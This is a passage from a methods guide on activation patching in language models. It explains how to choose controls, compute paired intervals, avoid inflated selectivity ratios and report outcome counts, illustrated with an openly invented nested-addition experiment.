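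A permutation test shows what the shared measurement would produce by itself. The researcher shuffles the patched scores, subtracts the same baseline again and recalculates the ratio. In the four-layer example, all 24 possible orders of T give a falling curve, so the observed fall is no evidence of a relation between T and C. This null assumes that T and C are unrelated, which Tu considers unrealistic for many pairs of measurements. To test whether the ratio changes across layers, the researcher can instead simulate a constant true ratio with realistic noise. If the ratio were always 2, T would rise from 0.2 to 2.4 across the four layers. It actually stays between 1.0 and 1.4, so with small enough errors the same data would be strong evidence against a constant ratio.

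Real controls can also supply a null distribution. For each model, *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* ran 50 control patches from a randomly chosen different item. Recovery from the matching item was near or above 1 and was higher than every control value in every model. With 50 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

A difference between two effects also needs a null distribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a preprint, removed a group of heads that seemed to copy text. The effect on the copying task was 0.412 nats, versus an average of 0.029 for random heads, a ratio of about 14. But removing the same heads also affected arithmetic, and the effect on copying was 0.139 nats larger than the effect on arithmetic. For random heads, the middle 90% of these differences ran from −0.130 to 0.163, a range that includes 0.139. The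 heads clearly matter more for copying than random heads do, but the evidence that they are specific to copying is weak.

### Ratios to answer-preserving and copy controls

No published study appears to divide a patch effect by the effect of a control called an "answer-preserving control" or a "copy control", so there is probably no such ratio to correct. Studies with similar controls combine the results in other ways.

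| Study | Control | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Massoli and colleagues | Donor with the same intermediate entity | Share of answers preserved |
| *Which Differences Matter?* | Same-rule and same-answer donors | Separate success rates |
| *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* | Recipient without the constraint | A threshold of 1 nat for each effect |
| *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* | Several, each with its own predicted answer | Differences, with both patches scored on the main patch's predicted answer |
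| Sathyanarayanan and colleagues | Random positions outside the reasoning | (T−C)/(T+C), with floors |
| *Whose Effect Is It?* | Whole activation at the same place | T/C, with an interval for C |

Dividing the rates that Massoli and colleagues report would give ratios in the hundreds, but these ratios would summarize the results poorly. The numerator would count only changes to the predicted new answer, while the denominator would count any change. At the lowest rate, the denominator would also be based on about three changed answers in more than 2,200 pairs.

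*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* acknowledges that its patching experiment has no same-value control. It warns against substituting a sham patch from another of its experiments, which tested something different.

The closest published correction concerns steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations instead of patching them. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a preprint, lists four errors in how it had described its own controls. One was that the researchers had used random directions of matched length only to check whether an effect was distinguishable, and had not subtracted the effect of these directions from the main results. When they did subtract it, the sign and status of the result stayed the same in five of eight cases. In one model, the estimate moved from −5.5 to −8.3.

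## Running and reporting the comparison: a worked case

The data in this example are invented. A researcher claims that a model's activation at the last position after layer 20 carries the inner sum of problems like (3+4)+2=9, and that later layers use this sum. The experiment has 400 recipient prompts, and the model answered all of them correctly before patching. Only 220 problems of this kind have a one-digit answer, so the set also includes problems with larger numbers that the model writes as single tokens.

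For the recipient (3+4)+2, the main donor is (1+3)+1=5. If the patch carries the inner sum, the model should answer 4+2=6. This donor is slightly better than (2+3)+1, which would predict an answer of 7. That is also the recipient's own inner sum, so a model disrupted by the patch might output it anyway. The same-variable donor is (5+2)+1=8, which has the same inner sum as the recipient. The random patch adds a random vector of the same length as the change made by the main patch. Every recipient receives every patch.

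| Output | Main donor | Same-variable donor | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's answer (9) | 170 | 310 | 356 |
| Answer predicted for the main donor (6) | 120 | not counted separately | 4 |
| Donor's own answer (5 or 8) | 60 | 56 | – |
| Main donor's inner sum (4) | 10 | not counted separately | not counted separately |
| Something else | 40 | 34 | 40 |

Self-patches changed no answers. A positive control patched the positions of both inner digits after the first layer, which should make the model solve (1+3)+2. It changed 360 answers.

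### Four ratios from one experiment

A paper could report any of these as its selectivity ratio:

| Outcome and control | Counts | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change, against same-variable donors | 230 and 90 | 2.6 | 35 points |
| Any change, against random patches | 230 and 44 | 5.2 | 46.5 points |
| Predicted answer, against random patches | 120 and 4 | 30 | 29 points |
| Any change, against self-patches | 230 and 0 | undefined | 57.5 points |

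The largest ratio occurs with the smallest difference. The ratio is so large because only 4 random patches happened to produce the predicted answer. Its Fieller interval runs from about 15 to about 1,200, and with 3 such cases instead of 4 it would have no upper limit.

The ratio of 2.6 has a different weakness, which is that copied and unexplained answers pull it towards 1. Its numerator includes 60 copied answers and 40 unexplained ones, and its denominator consists entirely of such answers (56 copied and 34 unexplained). They nearly cancel in the difference, which is (120 + 10 + 4 + 6)/400 = 35%. If another 60 recipients copied the donor's answer under each kind of donor, the ratio would fall to 290/150 = 1.9, but the difference would stay at 35%.

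The selectivity ratio of 5.2 compares the main patch with a control that has no donor, and so no answer to copy. The ratio would therefore be just as high if the 120 predicted answers had also been copied from the donor. The self-patch comparison shows only that the code works. Its ratio is undefined because the denominator is zero, and setting a floor of 0.1% on the denominator would change the ratio to 575.

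A fifth comparison, between the 310 unchanged answers and the 120, would be invalid. The inner-sum hypothesis predicts 9 for a same-variable donor, so the 310 unchanged answers match the prediction for that donor. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* gives each control its own target for this reason. In one of its examples, the recipient's intermediate value is 2 and its next step adds 3, while the donor's intermediate value is 12 and its final answer is 11. The target for this donor is 12+3=15, and another donor would have another target.

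The researcher can compare how often each donor produces a 6. With same-variable donors, any 6s are among the 34 answers counted as "something else". Even if all 34 were 6s, the main donor would still produce a 6 more often, by 21.5 points.

### An interval for the 29-point difference

Both patches used the same recipients, so the interval depends on how often their results disagree. Let c be the number of recipients that gave the predicted answer only after the main patch, and b the number that gave it only after the random patch. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which compares language models before and after fine-tuning, uses this standard error for n paired cases:

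$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sqrt{(b+c)-(c-b)^2/n}}{n}$$

Suppose one recipient gave the predicted answer after both patches. Then c = 119 and b = 3, so the standard error is √(122 − 116²/400)/400 = 0.0235. The 95% interval is 29 ± 4.6 points, or 24.4 to 33.6.

Pairing makes almost no difference here because the random patch rarely succeeds, but it greatly affects the margin of error for the 35-point difference. That margin is 4.7 points if all 90 recipients that changed with same-variable donors also changed with main donors, and 8.1 points if none did. The table of totals is compatible with both, so a reader can calculate the interval only if the researcher publishes the results for each recipient.

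The formula is unreliable when few results disagree. Take the 60 and 56 copied answers, and suppose all 56 recipients that copied a same-variable donor's answer also copied the main donor's. Only four results would disagree, all in the same direction, and the formula would give an interval of 0.02 to 1.98 points, which excludes zero. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability of a split this one-sided if each direction is equally likely, and gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a preprint on email agents, uses this test because a bootstrap would treat a few same-signed results as a stable average. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard intervals for paired comparisons contain the true difference too rarely in small samples.

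### Which claims survive

The results support a weaker form of the claim. The patched activation carries information that determines the inner sum, and in about 30% of recipients, later layers combine this information with the recipient's own outer number. A copied answer would have produced 5 instead of 6, and random patches of the same length almost never produced 6.

The claim that the activation carries only the inner sum fails. Patching copied the donor's own answer into 15% of recipients with main donors and 14% with same-variable donors. If 40 recipients copied the answer with both types of donor, the 1-point difference has an interval of −1.9 to 3.9 points. So copying occurs at about the same rate whether or not the inner sum differs.

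The same-variable donor's outer number, 1, can't by itself explain most of the 56 apparent copies. The main donor has the same outer number, so patching that number alone from the main donor would also produce 8, which the researcher would have counted as "something else". That category contains only 40 answers in total, no more than with random patches. The patch could still have carried both the inner sum and the outer number, which the model then added again.

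Without a copy control, such as a donor with a different operation, the experiment can't show whether the patched activation contains a finished sum or two digits that later layers add.

It also doesn't explain the 170 unchanged answers. The positive control shows that most recipients' answers can change, but it acts at an early layer, before the model has used the digits, so we can't treat its 90% rate as the maximum for a patch at layer 20. The logits would show whether the patch made 6 more likely in some of the 170 cases.

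### Fixing the predictions and the gates

The researcher should write down the predicted output for every recipient, donor and control before running any patch, and drop pairs in which two predictions are the same. The researcher should also choose the readout at this stage, because that choice can change the result severalfold.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked language models for a number between 1 and 30 and edited single neurons to change the choice. They predicted the direction of each effect beforehand and counted shifts of at most 0.05 nats as unresolved. For the main neuron in Qwen3-4B, 34 of 36 edits moved the output in the predicted direction, but so did 20 of 36 edits of a matched control neuron. By this count, the main neuron looks only 1.7 times as effective as the control. But the average size of its effect on the twelve original prompts was 0.636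 nats, about ten times the control's 0.060.

An experiment must meet certain conditions, called gates, before anyone interprets its result. In the worked case, the model must answer donors and recipients correctly, self-patches must change nothing, and the positive control must work. Merin calls a test "unscorable" if its accuracy gate or positive control fails. Otherwise, a variable counts as used if its patch beats a random one by at least 10 percentage points and the interval for the difference is above zero. It counts as unused if the interval's upper limit is below 2 points. Any other result is "unclear". By this rule, the 29-point difference counts as use.

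Such rules can turn out to be badly designed. In one of Merin's tests on Ouro-1.4B, the rule compared the patch with the stronger of two controls and returned "not used". That comparison later proved weak, and comparing the patch with random directions alone gave "unclear". Merin reports both verdicts and marks the second as an analysis made afterwards.

The code that applies the rules also needs a test. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* describes an audit of 299 decision rules written in advance. In one completed study, the audit found two rules for which no code could report either branch. Running the analysis on made-up data for every possible verdict, including failure, would reveal such gaps before the experiment.

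A gate should not select recipients by whether the patch changes their answer. Huang and Liu traced one edit in detail because it switched the answer from 17 to 15. Before the edit, the two answers were only 0.39 nats apart on that prompt, compared with a median gap of about 19.8 nats over 18 prompts. On a new prompt, the edit still shifted the probabilities, but the answer stayed at 17. So they present the switch as an example, not as evidence of how often such edits change answers.

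### Choosing the layer and position on separate prompts

Most experimenters don't know beforehand where a model holds a variable, so they try many layers and positions. They need separate prompts for this search. Here are invented results for four of the 24 layers searched, each tested on 100 selection prompts:

| Layer | Predicted answer, main patch | Predicted answer, random patch | Ratio | Difference |
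|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 0 | undefined | 6 points |
| 16 | 19 | 1 | 19 | 18 points |
| 20 | 33 | 2 | 16.5 | 31 points |
| 24 | 24 | 3 | 8 | 21 points |

Layer 16 has the highest selectivity ratio, although the main patch works much better at layer 20. If the random patch succeeded by chance once more at layer 16, that layer's ratio would halve to 9.5. With a floor of 0.1% in the denominator, layer 12 would have the highest ratio, 60, despite having the smallest effect.

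Choosing the layer with the highest ratio biases the reported ratio upward. If random patches produce the predicted answer 1% of the time at every layer, the chance that they never produce it in a sample of 100 prompts is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%, and the chance that they produce it exactly once is also about 37%. Among 24 layers, about nine will have a control count of zero and another nine a count of one. The highest ratios will therefore mostly come from layers where the count happened to be zero, and new prompts will usually produce a lower ratio there.

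Choosing the layer by difference avoids favoring small denominators, but the winning difference is still too high on the prompts used to choose it. If all 24 layers had a true difference of 29 points and independent errors, the best one would show about 38 points on 100 prompts. The final estimate must therefore come from new recipients. In the worked case, the difference at layer 20 fell from 31 points on the selection prompts to 29 on the 400 recipients, while the ratio rose from 16.5 to 30.

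*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure to study when models answer a question themselves and when they accept a score penalty to consult an expert. The researchers scanned eight layers at three positions using 128 questions, then fixed one layer at each of two positions. They tested these two layer-position pairs on 512 questions from a different benchmark. In 18 of 36 comparisons, patches in both directions significantly shifted the choice as predicted, after correction for multiple tests. The other 18 comparisons are informative failures because the layers and positions were fixed. Choosing a new layer for each comparison could have hidden some of these failures.

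A procedure described as "held out" can still involve some selection on the test cases. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two versions in its own tests. The first chooses candidate layers on other cases but then takes the best layer and position within each test case, so each result is partly a maximum over noise. The second fixes all layers and positions before evaluating the test cases.

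Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, a preprint on whether models' explanations draw on what caused their answers, argues for a stricter rule. Under this rule, researchers choose the place by how well it represents the variable, never by the effect of the patch, and analyse the test data only once. This prevents them from searching for any place that moves the output, but it can lead them to one where patching has no effect. In Merin's capital-city task, the country was easy to read at the last token, yet patching there did nothing. Choosing by effect on separate prompts avoids that problem, provided the researcher counts predicted answers rather than all changed answers, which would favour late layers, where the patch carries the donor's finished answer.

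The architecture can also rule out some places to patch. You et al. note that in Gemma-4-E4B, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse attention information from earlier layers. Later layers therefore read the activations from layer 23 on only at the last position, so a patch to those activations at any other position cannot change the answer, whatever they contain.

If an experimenter fits a direction instead of choosing a layer, the control should be fitted the same way. In one of Eftekharizadeh's models, a direction fitted to a misleading cue had a larger effect than a random direction of matched geometry in all three runs. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. With only the random control, that share of the effect would have seemed specific to the cue.

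### Running the controls on the same recipients

Every patch should use the same recipients, layer, position and readout. You and colleagues compare each patched run with an unpatched run from the same batch, do likewise for each random patch, and subtract:

$$(\text{patched}-\text{unpatched})-(\text{random}-\text{unpatched})$$

Measuring the unpatched score separately for each patch corrects for small numerical differences between batches.

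The researcher should record how far each patch moves the activation. Huang and Liu found that patching one attention head shifted a logit difference by 0.153 nats, while patching a control head shifted it by at most 0.000076, a ratio of about 2,000. But the control patch moved its head's output only 4.4% as far as the first patch did, so Huang and Liu conclude that the comparison doesn't settle whether the effect is specific to the first head.

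A control can also be weaker than its name suggests. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, the preprint with the audit, measured how strongly researchers must steer a model in ordinary chat and in multi-step agent tasks. It lists four such cases among its own controls:

- **Matched random directions.** As described earlier, the researcher had not subtracted their effect from the main results. How much subtraction matters depends partly on how the random effects are combined.
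- **A length-controlled score.** The score was supposed to be independent of the length of the model's answer, but a correlation with length remained.
- **Paired items.** The logs contained the same items in both settings, but a later filter removed incoherent answers. At one steering strength, it removed all 200 chat answers and left two agent answers. The two curves then covered different ranges, and a default value gave the poorly measured point the greatest weight.
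- **A two-part gate.** A model was supposed to show an effect of at least 25 points and to beat random directions. The code checked only the first condition, and applying the second would have removed one case.

According to the preprint, none of these errors changes a reported number or verdict. This holds for the first error only because the main analysis remained uncorrected. The filtering error affected one case, which the researcher had already excluded for another reason. The names were still wrong, and a reader who relied on "paired" or "matched" would have thought the study had protection it didn't have.

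The filtering error can more than double the selectivity ratio in the worked case. Suppose 25 of the 40 unexplained answers after random patches are not numbers, and the software discards them. The rate of change for random patches falls from 44/400 = 11% to 19/375 = 5.1%, and the ratio rises from 5.2 to 11.3, even though the model's behavior is the same. Keeping invalid outputs in a separate category prevents this error, and reporting each control's formula and the number of recipients left after filtering would reveal it.

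### Reporting counts before ratios

The main result should be a table of what the model produced after every patch. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) does this for models that find the largest of several numbers. It sorts the answers to 400 held-out pairs into five categories, including "other" and a hybrid that joins one number's first digit to another's last digit. It also states which category takes precedence when an answer fits two.

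A report should give the denominator of each rate. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes the share of all answers that change from the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. In the worked case, these are 57.5% and 42.5%, which add up to 100% because every recipient started out correct. If the researcher had kept another 100 recipients with wrong initial answers, and 80 of those answers had changed, the first rate would have been 310/500 = 62%, but the second would still have been 42.5%.

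Copied answers also need an unpatched baseline. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) reports the increase in donor answers over the unpatched run. In the worked case this baseline is zero, because every recipient began with its own correct answer, which no donor shared. Random patches may still produce the donor's answer by chance, so the researcher should count those cases separately.

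The report should also give the number of planned and completed trials, as *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* does. Its main patches produced the predicted answer in 0 of 384 trials, so a ratio is unnecessary. When the control rarely succeeds, an upper limit on its success rate is more useful than a ratio. Ma and Rui report that the 95% upper limit for their control rates never exceeded 0.17, far below the main patch's peak in either model.

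A ratio can be reported after the counts if its denominator is large enough. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* divides the effect of donors with unrelated tokens by that of matched donors. For one rule in Qwen 3-4B, matched donors raised accuracy only from 0% to 7%, so the paper calls the ratio uninformative and reports another rule instead. Without a stated reason, readers couldn't tell this switch from choosing the rule with the better result.

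One sentence can report the central result of the invented experiment: "Main donors produced the predicted answer in 120 of 400 recipients, and random patches did so in 4 of the same 400, a difference of 29 percentage points (95% interval 24.4 to 33.6)." The next sentence should report the 60 and 56 copied answers, because leaving them out would make the patch look cleaner than it is.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Check |
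|---|---|---|
| Self-patches change answers | The code writes to the wrong place, or the runs differ numerically | Compare the logits with an unpatched run from the same batch |
| Self-patches pass, but no patch has an effect | The patch never takes effect, or later layers don't read that place | Patch the last position after the last layer, which must reproduce the donor's output |
| The control effect is exactly zero for every pair | The readout subtracts an answer's logit from itself | Use the log-probability of the recipient's answer |
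| Many answers change, but few to the predicted one | Disturbance or copied answers | Sort the outputs by category |
| Same-variable donors often produce their own answer | The patch comes too late or carries the donor's outer number | Try earlier layers on separate prompts |
| The ratio is in the hundreds | The control succeeded in very few cases or hardly moved the activation | Report both counts and the length of both changes |
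| The ratio collapses on new prompts | The researcher chose the layer for its small denominator | Choose by difference and estimate on new recipients |
| A fitted direction easily beats random ones | The fitting procedure finds effective directions whatever the labels | Fit a control direction to scrambled labels |
| The main patch and its control have different sample sizes | A filter removed more outputs from one of them | Keep invalid outputs as a category |
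| Answers switch on only a few prompts | The two answers were nearly tied before the patch | Report the unpatched margins and test new prompts |
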